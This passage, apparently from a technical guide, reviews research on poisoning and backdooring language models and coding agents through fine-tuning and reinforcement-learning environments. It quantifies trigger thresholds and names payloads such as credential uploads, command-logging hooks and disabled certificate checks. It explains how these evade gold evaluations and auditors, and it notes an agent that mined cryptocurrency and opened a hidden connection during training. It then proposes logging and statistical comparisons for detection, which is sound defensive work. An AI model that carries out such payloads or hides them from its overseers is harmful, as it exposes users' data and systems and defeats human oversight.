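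Setting the derivatives to zero gives the strength of the trait when the trigger appears in an ordinary conversation:

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data ($q = 0$) leaves it at 0.03. With only 50 poisoned lists, no amount of clean data could raise the strength above about 0.03, because clean data doesn't reduce the term $c/n_p$.

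Further experiments mostly support this account. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. In the reward-gaming experiment, replacing the matched clean examples with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7 to 9.7 percent, and replacing them with math problems lowered it to 6.0 percent. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait.

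But the formula cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. It also leaves out the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, even though the same model never learned the German backdoor with a simpler optimizer.

These experiments trained small models on example answers, not with reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how strongly the effect would appear in an agent. If the effect carries over, the company couldn't rule out a backdoor by training a trial agent on each supplier's package separately and looking for bad behavior. The twelfth package could look harmless in its trial and still produce a backdoor when combined with the other eleven.

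### How many poisoned examples are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether enough clean data would stop the poison from working. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and trained the larger ones on far more text. The poison was meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

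At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. These models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not prevent the backdoor.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80 percent.

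The German backdoor barely changed the clean scores of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which stayed within 1 point of the original's on eight standard benchmarks. In another experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly before fine-tuning, 50 after fine-tuning without poison, and 75 after fine-tuning with poison. A developer who took the lower score as a sign of poisoning would have picked the clean model. Souly and colleagues suspect that the poisoned model did better because its training set was more varied.

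Other experiments also found thresholds that depended on the number of poisoned examples, though the thresholds varied a lot. The threshold was about 32 for Bowers and colleagues' classifiers. Guo and colleagues used 200 poisoned samples in their attack on RLVR. Models never learned Pallakonda and colleagues' upload backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the training data, and it became common once there were about 1,000.

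Chance also mattered near the threshold. In four runs that differed only in their random seed, the attack success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. The final training errors were almost identical, so a company watching its training curves would have had no warning of the backdoor.

Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, cautioned that the near-constant number may not hold for larger models or more complex behavior, such as writing flawed code. An agent's payload may take several steps and depend on what the agent finds, so 250 is not a safe estimate for the coding example.

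Clean training weakened the backdoors when it came after the poison. In the Llama experiments, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 further clean examples. Corrective training aimed at the payload worked much faster. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 percent. Similar training brought the rate to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

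They do not say whether these questions contained the trigger, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the trigger would have added. But they knew the payload was a switch to German. A company that knows neither the trigger nor the payload could not choose its corrective examples so well.

The effect of some poisons does not depend on the absolute number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) used innocuous-looking answers to give a model a general liking for a chosen subject, Catholicism, and measured success by asking the model to name its favorites in 50 different ways. Doubling the dataset from 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples to 4,000 and 6,000 kept the poisoned share at 40 percent and did not change how well the poison worked.

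The most likely explanation is that this poison had no trigger. It was meant to change the model's preferences everywhere, so every clean example contradicted it by showing ordinary preferences. Clean examples that lack a backdoor's rare trigger phrase do not contradict the backdoor in the same way. If this is right, the poisons that clean data dilutes also tend to be the ones that ordinary questions can reveal.

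But even triggered attacks may depend on the percentage of data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues note that Rando and Tramèr's attack through human feedback failed when less than about 5 percent of the feedback was poisoned. Draganov and colleagues built a triggered version of their attack, in which mentions of Ronald Reagan brought out the preference for Catholicism. They tested it only with a half-poisoned training set, so it is unknown whether a smaller share would have worked.

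## What have experiments with poisoned reinforcement learning measured?

Most of the backdoors described so far came from training on example answers. A poisoned environment works through reward instead, and few experiments have measured that directly. In some, the attacker alters the environment, as the twelfth supplier does in the coding example. In others, the attacker plants the backdoor earlier, and the experiment measures how later reinforcement learning affects it.

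### Two hundred poisoned prompts

Guo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the coding example, altering only the text of some tasks. They trained five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science or programming. Each training set had 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary problems, and the poisoned runs added 200 poisoned prompts. The payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

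Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request. The prompt's instructions, which also served as the trigger, led the model to stop writing as soon as it refused. The verifier checked only the answer to the ordinary problem, so a refusal contained no answer and earned no reward, while a response that complied could earn the full reward. GRPO therefore made compliance more likely, even though the verifier worked as designed.

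The table gives the results after training on mathematics, in percent. The clean versions trained on the ordinary problems alone.

| Model | Attack success, clean | Attack success, poisoned | Task score, clean | Task score, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5 | 74.4 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 73.2 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
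| Llama3-8B | 10.7 | 75.7 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Across all fifteen combinations of model and subject, poisoning changed the task score by between −0.4 and +1.4 points. Scores on trigger-free safety tests fell by at most 0.6 points. The company's paired test on 400 tasks reliably detects a drop of 4.4 points, so it would very probably have passed all fifteen models. The average reward during training looked normal too.

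In Guo and colleagues' results table, the attack success rate averages 69.0 percent for the fifteen poisoned models and 15.3 percent for their clean counterparts. The difference of about 54 points is smaller than the 73 percent average loss of safety they report in their abstract.

Two details complicate even that difference. The researchers counted a request as a success if any of eight attempts produced harmful text, so if every request were equally vulnerable, a rate of 67.1 percent would mean only about 13 percent per attempt. The trigger's wording also raised compliance without any poisoning. When the researchers put it in front of harmful requests to the original Qwen2.5-7B, average compliance on three jailbreak benchmarks rose from about 14 percent to 23.5 percent.

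Reasoning before answering did not prevent the payload in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. After poisoned mathematics training, its attack success rate was 84.2 percent overall, 83.0 percent for responses of fewer than 500 tokens, and 87.0 percent for those of more than 1,500.

### Does reward plant a different kind of backdoor?

Guo and colleagues also planted a jailbreak backdoor by supervised fine-tuning and compared it with the one planted by reinforcement learning. The comparison used one 3-billion-parameter model and only poisoned training data. The table gives percentages, and its last two rows show attack success after a defense.

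| Measure | Original model | Supervised, 50 examples | Supervised, 200 examples | Reinforcement learning, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, familiar kinds of request | 13.9 | 67.4 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Attack success, new kinds of request | 21.7 | 27.4 | 38.9 | 81.9 |
| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| General task score | 45.6 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
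| Attack success after CleanGen | 13.5 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 57.0 |
| Attack success after CROW | 13.0 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 61.0 |

With 200 examples, the supervised backdoor damaged ordinary behavior more, and the researchers conclude that it would be easier to detect. This holds for a safety test, where the score fell by 8.1 points, but less so for a gold evaluation, because the general task score fell by only 2.9 points. The company's paired test would miss a drop of that size more often than not. A fairer comparison uses 50 supervised examples, which were enough to match the other backdoor on familiar requests and lowered general performance by 1.1 points.

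The clearer difference is in how far the behavior spread. The reinforcement learning backdoor worked on 81.9 percent of the new requests, which asked for harmful agent actions and harmful code. It also held up much better against two defenses designed for backdoors, CleanGen and CROW. CleanGen compares the model's word choices with a second model's and replaces suspicious ones. CROW briefly retrains the model on clean examples while slightly disturbing its internal inputs.

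Guo and colleagues think supervised training ties particular prompts to particular answers, while reinforcement learning changes how the model decides. They may be right, but the comparison can't isolate that cause because the triggers also differed. The supervised trigger was a single invented word, and the reinforcement learning trigger was a long set of instructions.

That long trigger is also the main reason the result may not apply to the coding example. The researchers acknowledge that a targeted search could find it more easily than a short phrase, and that they showed the attack only for jailbreaks. Someone who wants a jailbreak can type the trigger into their own prompt, but an attacker who wants a company's agent to run an extra command during a bug fix needs a trigger that turns up in somebody else's work, and nobody would write this one by accident.

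### Poisoned simulators

Researchers have also studied poisoned environments with agents that play games or control robots. SleeperNets, an attack from 2024, changed the rewards in the agent's training records so that the attacker's chosen action earned the highest reward whenever the trigger was present. Changing those records often requires malware on the victim's training machine. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) identified another weakness in earlier attacks, which relied on rewards far outside the environment's normal range and failed once the developer enforced that range. In the coding example the reward is either 0 or 1, so the developer could easily reject a reward of 50.

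The simulator attack of Rathbun and colleagues, which doesn't change the reward function, avoids both problems. It relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task. If the trigger appears in training and the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. The agent then does badly and earns less reward.

The researchers prove that an agent that learns the best possible strategy in the poisoned simulator always takes the attacker's action when the trigger appears, assuming that random behavior is never optimal. They also prove that, without the trigger, this agent behaves optimally in the honest version of the simulator. In this setting, the attacker doesn't have to trade clean performance against attack success, and better training improves both.

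Real agents only approach the optimum, but their measured results are close to what the theory predicts. On three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger present in 1 percent of training steps, the attack succeeded between 92.4 and 98.5 percent of the time. The poisoned agents' average return (the total reward collected in a run) was 6 percent below an unpoisoned agent's on one task, 11 percent above it on another and about the same on the third. The 6 percent loss was roughly as large as the ordinary variation between training runs. On four Atari games, with the trigger in 0.3 percent of steps, the attack succeeded at least 97.6 percent of the time.

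SleeperNets did slightly better on the Atari games, with a success rate of 100 percent, but an adapted version failed almost completely on the three robot tasks. On another task, in which a robot had to cross an intersection, the adapted version succeeded 99.8 percent of the time but reduced the average clean return from 238.4 to 158.6. A gold evaluation would probably have revealed that drop. The simulator attack reduced the return on the same task by only 5 percent.

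An attacker may be able to poison training without altering the environment. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) describes an attack in which a developer trains with a ready-made policy from a third party. The policy acts in a legitimate environment and corrupts 3 percent of the training data. Attack success peaked above 90 percent.

These agents are much simpler than a coding agent, so the success rates may not carry over. Each learns one task, and the payload is a single fixed action, such as accelerating. In the three robot simulations, the trigger was an artificial flag added to the agent's inputs.

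### Backdoors planted before reinforcement learning

The remaining experiments use language models and poison an earlier stage of training. They show what the other eleven suppliers' sound environments might do to a backdoor the coding agent already has, but not that the twelfth supplier could teach it one through rewards. No experiment in this section combines all three elements of the coding example: a poisoned environment, a language-model agent and a harmful action as the payload.

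In practice, the supervised and reinforcement learning stages overlap, because labs also train models to copy successful runs from environments. A supplier whose tasks are used for that training could also poison the supervised stage, and the lab would then apply reinforcement learning to an agent that already has the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining, the first stage of training, by altering only 0.1 percent of the text, and their command-line backdoor survived the clean training that followed. Pallakonda and colleagues planted their upload backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, then tried a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the upload on poisoned examples. Because the attacker chose that reward, the experiment doesn't answer the company's harder question of what ordinary rewards do to a backdoor.

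### Repairing the clean score

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a coding model for others to download. The attacker plants the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, then repairs the damage with reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 coding tasks. The trigger is a keyword in the result of a tool call, such as the contents of a file the agent has just read.

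The table shows results for two models at each of these stages. The payload here makes the user's computer send the attacker every command typed afterwards. The researchers measured attack success on five public repositories that were not used in the poisoned training. All figures are percentages.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before poisoning | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
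| After supervised poisoning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| After 6 steps of reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 39.6 | 95.5 |
| After 12 steps | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before poisoning | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| After supervised poisoning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| After 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 48.6 | 82.2 |
| After 22 steps | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Right after the poisoning, the smaller model had lost 6.9 points on one benchmark and 4.8 on the other. If the company's 400 gold tasks behaved like these benchmarks, a paired test would probably detect a loss of either size. The company might still not suspect an attack, because Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points.

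Six steps later, the losses were 3.6 and 3.3 points, which the test would flag only a little more than half the time. After twelve steps, the model was 4.6 points better than the original on one benchmark and 2.0 points worse on the other. A developer who saw only these final scores could reasonably call the model an improvement, although the backdoor worked slightly more often than before the repair.

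The original model's score isn't quite the right comparison, though, because that model never had those twelve steps of extra training. An unpoisoned model with the same extra training might have scored higher than 35.6 percent. Running that comparison could reveal a loss that the repair had hidden.

The larger model did not recover nearly as well. After 22 steps, it was still 4.4 points below the original on TerminalBench-Lite and 7.0 points below on SWE-bench Verified, so a gold evaluation would have a good chance of catching it. Syros and colleagues attribute much of the loss to timeouts, probably because the model had learned longer reasoning from a larger teacher model. With timed-out runs excluded, it scored 6.5 points above the original on TerminalBench-Lite and 1.3 points below it on SWE-bench Verified. Whether the company notices this poison could therefore depend on its harness's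 time limit.

The backdoor was also selective. In eleven of twelve combinations of model, payload and amount of poison, the researchers saw no payload without the trigger. In the twelfth, the false-trigger rate was 5 percent. They could also make the payload depend on which harness the agent was running in.

But the attack needed a lot of poison. The success rates in the table come from training sets with a quarter of the examples poisoned. When one in six was poisoned, attack success on unfamiliar repositories ranged from 32.7 to 63.4 percent across models and payloads. The poisoned examples also contained written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, attack success on those repositories fell to 1.0 percent for the smaller model and zero for the larger. An engineer who read the agent's reasoning on a triggered task might well notice the attack, but running the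 agent on a gold set without the trigger never produces that reasoning.

### When honest rewards strengthen the backdoor

Unlike the *Kerkoporta* backdoor, which worked well before reinforcement learning began, the one studied in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) hardly worked until then. Supervised poisoning taught two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to call an outside tool that the attacker controls (the paper's "oracle"). After this stage, attack success was between 0 and 0.2 percent.

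Zhang then applied reinforcement learning with unaltered data, rewards and training code. The attack success rate rose to 40–98 percent on inputs like those in training and to 13–30 percent on held-out inputs.

The attacker can make the oracle return correct answers every time, so calling it earns more reward than the model's own attempts. Suppose the coding agent solves about a quarter of bugs of a certain kind by itself. In a group of eight attempts, one calls the oracle and passes, and two of the other seven pass unaided. GRPO gives each passing attempt +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The seven unaided attempts average −0.18, so the update favors calling the oracle over working without it.

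If the agent initially makes a call in 0.2 percent of its attempts, only about one in 63 groups of attempts contains a call. Each group that does makes further calls more likely, so the next ones come sooner. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen something the model never does, so where the measured rate was zero, the model presumably made calls too rarely for the test to detect.

A check before reinforcement learning would therefore be of little use. Even if the company knew the payload and ran the right inputs, it would expect at most two calls in 1,000 trials. A check afterward with gold tasks could also miss the payload, because gold tasks are held out by design and the payload was much rarer on held-out inputs than on inputs resembling the training tasks. The company might learn more from the agent's actions in the training environments, and Zhang recommends monitoring behavior both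 during and after reinforcement learning.

The gold score could even go up if the company's harness lets the agent reach the oracle, because the agent can then pass the tests with correct fixes it didn't work out itself. If the harness blocks outside connections, the agent's calls to the oracle fail and the score may drop, which would give the company a reason to investigate.

Zhang found that the oracle's replies during training could also instill biases, such as a preference for a brand, that persisted in deployment even when the model called no tools, so blocking the oracle wouldn't remove them. One plausible mechanism is that GRPO strengthens everything in a passing attempt, including any praise for a product repeated from the oracle. A gold set scored only by software tests wouldn't measure the preference.

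Existing detectors also did badly. Traditional guard models, which screen text for harmful content, did not flag the attack. Language models that Zhang used as auditors had a precision of only 4.5 percent, or about 21 false alarms for every real case they flagged, even after repeated improvements to their prompts.

### What survives a developer's own training

Calling the oracle helped the model earn reward, but most payloads would not. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a payload that uploads a file of the user's credentials, which does not help the model fix bugs. They planted it in three coding models, then put those models through clean training, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful coding runs and 150 steps of GRPO.

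The table gives attack success on 100 triggered trials and the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 software bugs. All figures are percentages.

| Model and measure | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After clean fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters: attack success | – | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 billion parameters: tasks solved | 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
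| 7 billion parameters: attack success | – | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 billion parameters: tasks solved | 0 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 30 billion parameters: attack success | – | 100 | 7 | 8 |
| 30 billion parameters: tasks solved | 33.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but clean reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Zhan and colleagues point out that earlier work had found similar results. In *Malice in Agentland*, GRPO raised agents' task success but left attack success essentially unchanged. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that a backdoor for writing insecure code survived reinforcement learning meant to make the model safe.

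It is tempting to explain this by the missing trigger alone, since clean tasks never give the verifier a payload to penalize. But the clean fine-tuning data didn't contain the trigger either, and it still did most of the damage to the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues explain the effect of fine-tuning with an approximation for one small update:

$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$$

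Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's weights before and after the update, and $\eta$ is the step size. The backdoor error, $L_{bd}$, measures how far the model is from producing the payload when it sees the trigger. $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the backdoor error and the clean training error, and each points in the direction in which its error grows fastest. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and learning the clean task increases the backdoor error, which weakens the backdoor. If they point in broadly the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

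In all three models the product was negative right after poisoning, which fits the losses in the table. The researchers then adjusted the poisoned models before giving them to the simulated developer, which made the backdoor stronger and the product slightly positive. After the same clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, attack success was 22 percent in the smallest model, 76 percent in the middle one and 36 percent in the largest. The attacker had no access to the developer's training data. The approximation describes one step of fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning had so little effect.

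Reinforcement learning may sometimes have increased attack success. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the success rate rose from 6 to 12 percent in the 30-billion-parameter model and from 34 to 42 percent in the adjusted 7-billion-parameter model. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so both increases are smaller than two standard errors if we treat the trials as independent. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increases would recur.

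A gold evaluation would easily have revealed the damage to the largest model. Poisoning cut the number of bugs the model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and the clean training never reversed the loss. But a developer would need the unpoisoned model's score for comparison, and someone who downloads a finished model may not have that score.

The 7-billion-parameter model would have appeared to improve steadily, solving none of the 300 bugs before poisoning, then 13, 20 and finally 27. The researchers also saw no uploads in 100 trigger-free trials at any point they checked during reinforcement learning. They used one harness, one payload and a fixed amount of training, so longer or different training might have removed the backdoor completely. If the company's coding agent kept the same 20 percent attack success rate, it would upload credentials in about ten of the 50 triggered tasks it meets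 each day.

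## What if the payload appears in the test but nothing scores it?

A company can have the trigger in its gold set and still miss the payload. A coding verifier runs the project's tests, and the result is the same whether or not the agent also contacted an unknown server, copied a password file, turned off a security check or used ten times the usual computing time.

Suppose 13 of the 400 gold tasks contain the trigger, and in 12 of those runs (3 percent of the total) the agent sends a request to an outside server. If the requests never affect a test result, the solve rate does not change, but a log of network destinations would show them. The log helps only because the gold set contains the trigger, so the company also has to consider which inputs it tests.

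### Payloads that end the task and payloads that run alongside it

Syros and colleagues call a payload "truncating" if it ends the task and "interleaving" if it runs alongside the task. Their truncating payload deletes the files the agent is working on, which leaves nothing to fix. One interleaving payload is the hook described earlier, which sends the attacker every command the user types afterwards. Another gives the attacker remote access to the machine. In both interleaving cases, the agent can still fix the bug.

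Even a truncating payload might not lower the gold score enough to notice. The agent would normally have solved about seven of the twelve affected tasks, so the solve rate would fall by 1.8 points, and the company's paired test reliably detects only drops of 4.4 points or more. But an engineer who read the failed runs would probably notice the missing files. With an interleaving payload, about seven of the twelve runs would succeed, and people have less reason to read successful runs.

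The test harness can also stop a payload from working. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a training setup that allows connections only to approved services, so that coding agents can't download the reference solution. In a gold evaluation with the same restriction, the agent would try to contact the attacker's server and fail. A log of successful connections would miss the attempt, so the company should also record blocked attempts. Syros and colleagues count attempts and successes separately. In one configuration, the smaller model issued the payload in 41.3 percent of triggered trials, but the payload worked in only 32.7 percent because the model sometimes got the command wrong.

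### Agents that leak data and finish the job

Boisvert and colleagues measured a payload of this kind in *Malice in Agentland*, where agents leak the user's details or goal to an outside server. In a sample conversation, an agent looks up a customer's record, sends customer data to the server, and then changes an order as requested.

They tested three points of entry:

- **Training data.** The attacker supplies recorded demonstrations, some of which contain the trigger followed by the leak.
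- **Base model.** The developer starts from a model that already has the backdoor and trains it on clean data.
- **Environment.** The attacker plants instructions for a teacher agent to follow, as described earlier.

One benchmark was τ-Bench, in which agents handle customer requests for a shop (115 test tasks) or an airline (25). The other was WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on websites.

In the shop setting, the training set had about 4,000 clean samples. Adding 40 poisoned ones had no effect, and 80 gave an attack success rate of 1 percent, but 100 gave 97.1 percent. The web agents' training set had about 45,000 clean samples, and it took at least 225 poisoned ones for the payload to occur at all. With 454, the attack success rate was 99.1 percent.

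The other two points of entry also worked. After training on thousands of clean samples, a backdoor in the base model still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on τ-Bench and every time on the web tasks. It was much more persistent than the credential upload Zhan and colleagues studied, which clean fine-tuning mostly removed. One possible reason is that Boisvert and colleagues did their clean training on τ-Bench at a tenth of the learning rate they had used to plant the backdoor.

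After the agents trained in a poisoned environment, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time on τ-Bench and 91.7 percent on the web tasks. Here the trigger was the planted instruction itself, which an agent might obey without any poisoning. Before the poisoned training, the agents obeyed it 17 and 41 percent of the time, respectively.

The table shows the effect of poisoned training data on the shop tasks, in percent, for two models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

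| Training | 3B: tasks completed | 3B: attack success | 7B: tasks completed | 7B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | – | 22.6 | – |
| Clean | 36.8 | – | 41.7 | – |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0 | 47.0 | 35.4 | 99.7 |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5 | 99.7 | 36.5 | 100 |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6 | 100 | 39.1 | 100 |

All six poisoned models scored lower than their clean counterparts, by 2.3 to 7.2 points, though the paper says they match the clean baselines. The standard error of each difference is about 3.7 points, so only the largest gap is significant at the 5 percent level, and barely. I don't think this proves either that the poison harms task success or that it doesn't.

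A developer who compared the 7-billion-parameter model with its untrained version would see a gain of 13 to 17 points and might be pleased with the data. Boisvert and colleagues see this gain as a perverse incentive to adopt compromised models.

### Longer reasoning with the same answer

A payload can also waste computation. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six reasoning models to reason for much longer before answering when an oddly worded request asked them to check their work. The poisoned examples put a long, fluent but useless passage before the real reasoning. An attack counted as successful if the reasoning was more than twice the usual median length.

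The table gives results for the longer of two versions of this passage on two sets of math problems. The accuracy columns show how much the trigger changed accuracy, in percent.

| Model | MATH-500: length | MATH-500: accuracy | GSM8K: length | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 17.6× | −37.1 | 62.6× | −81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 14.9× | −8.4 | 63.9× | −5.3 |
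| OpenR1-Qwen, 7B | 10.7× | −9.1 | 51.3× | −26.7 |
| Light-R1-DS, 7B | 16.4× | −23.1 | 57.4× | −85.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 17.1× | 0 | 54.8× | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 12.1× | −7.7 | 59.6× | 0 |

Every attack in the table had a success rate of 100 percent. Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than 7 percent in either direction.

The attack preserves the final answer mostly in the two largest models, although Liu and colleagues present it as answer-preserving. The smallest model and one of the 7-billion-parameter models lost more than 80 percent on GSM8K, so a gold set with enough triggered problems would reveal those backdoors through wrong answers alone. For the 14-billion-parameter model, only the length and cost would reveal the backdoor.

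Length is easy to measure, and it distinguished triggered reasoning from ordinary reasoning much better than writing style did. A classifier trained on stylistic features was only 66.7 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The choice of average matters, however. If twelve of the company's 400 gold runs became 17 times as long, and those tasks were otherwise typical, mean token use would rise by 48 percent, but the median would hardly change. A short time limit could also turn some of these runs into failures, as happened with the larger *Kerkoporta* model.

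### Insecure code that passes its tests

The payload may be in the code the agent delivers. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies coding agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools to score better on a benchmark. The underlying model's weights don't change, so this isn't the kind of reinforcement learning in the coding example, but it raises the same problem for a grader.

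In Roesner and Kohno's poisoned benchmark, agents had to fetch data from test servers with untrusted security certificates. They could pass only by turning off the certificate check, which normally protects a connection from interception. Roesner and Kohno then gave the evolved agents ordinary tasks involving public websites. In the successful attacks, the agents turned the check off in all 30 solutions. Agents that had evolved on a clean version never did.

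The attack failed with some models, and on one of the three systems it worked only after the researchers changed the system's own instructions. Where it worked, it carried over to tasks in which the secure connection was incidental, such as looking up a city's coordinates. The agents disabled the check in 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions while still completing the task.

Any task with a secure web connection can set off this behavior, so a coding gold set might well contain the trigger. The code would still pass ordinary functional tests. A security scanner could find the disabled check, but the company would need to know how often its earlier agent wrote insecure code for comparison.

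Agents that haven't been poisoned also write insecure code that passes functional tests. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs of agents writing or repairing security-sensitive code. In 170 of them, or 16.5 percent, the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a far weaker model than today's best, so the rate for a current agent could be very different.

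If the company's earlier agent had this rate, about 66 of its 400 gold patches would be insecure. A poison that added twelve more would raise the count to 78, an increase of only about 1.1 standard errors for two independent runs. Twelve disabled certificate checks would be much easier to notice if the earlier agent had never disabled one, so the company should count each kind of weakness separately, as well as the total.

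### What to record and how to compare it

The company can run its earlier agent and its new one on the same tasks, in the same harness, and compare the following records:

| What to record | How to compare it with the earlier agent |
|---|---|
| Commands and tool calls, including failed ones | Share of tasks with each kind of action |
| Files read, changed or created | Share of tasks that touch credentials, startup files or anything else outside the repository |
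| Hosts contacted, including blocked attempts | Share of tasks that involve a host outside a fixed list |
| Dependencies added | Packages and versions chosen for the same task |
| Security weaknesses in the patch | Count of each kind, using the same scanner |
| Length in tokens and steps | Ratio for each task, along with the mean, median and longest runs |
| Cost in money and computing time | Ratio for each task, with the same hardware and time limits |
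| Recommendations | Share of answers that name each vendor or product, on tasks with a real choice |

The company needs several of these records because a payload may show up in only one. Syros and colleagues' hook changes a startup file and may contact the attacker only when the user next types a command. In that case, the list of files would reveal the hook during the test, but the list of hosts might not. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) describes agents that learned to favor one translation tool while still translating correctly. The record of tool calls would show that preference, but the translations would not. The brand bias that Zhang's models learned from an oracle would show up only in recommendations.

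Network records have revealed unwanted behavior in an agent that nobody had poisoned. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a coding agent that mined cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during reinforcement learning. The first warning came from a cloud firewall, not from the training curves. The developers found the responsible runs by matching the times of the firewall's alerts with their records of the agent's actions, so it helps to give every log entry a time and a run number.

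Comparing two agents also avoids having to decide in advance what counts as malicious. Boisvert and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to judge their agents' actions. On the web tasks it caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89 percent of harmless actions. Sending customer data to a server may be a normal part of one job and a leak in another, but a sudden increase in how often an agent does it from one version to the next deserves attention in either case.

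The earlier agent must predate training on the suspect supplier's environments, because if both versions have the backdoor, they may behave identically. The company should also finalize its list of known hosts before the comparison, using a separate batch of the earlier agent's runs. If it builds the list from the runs it compares, the earlier agent has no unfamiliar hosts by definition, and even an unchanged later agent may look suspicious.

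### The price of measuring many properties

With enough properties, some will differ by chance. Suppose the company compares 40 of them, each at the 5 percent significance level. Even if nothing has changed, it should expect about two significant differences. If the properties are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each property then needs a p-value below 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5 percent.

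The twelve unusual network runs pass this stricter test. Suppose that only the new agent contacted an unlisted host in twelve tasks, and that there were no tasks where only the other agent did. If both agents were equally likely to do so, each of these twelve tasks would be like a coin toss between them. The probability that all twelve involved the same agent would be $2 \times (1/2)^{12}$, or about 0.0005.

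Without a correction for testing many properties, six such tasks would be enough for significance. With 40 properties the company needs eleven, and with 1,000 it needs sixteen, so testing 1,000 hosts one by one would miss the twelve runs. It should therefore test "any unlisted host" as one property and look up the individual hosts afterwards.

Bonferroni can be too strict when the aim is to choose what to investigate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged properties. The company sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

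$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then flags the first $k$ properties. Here $q$ is the tolerated share of false alarms, such as 5 percent. The table gives invented results for the four smallest of 40 p-values.

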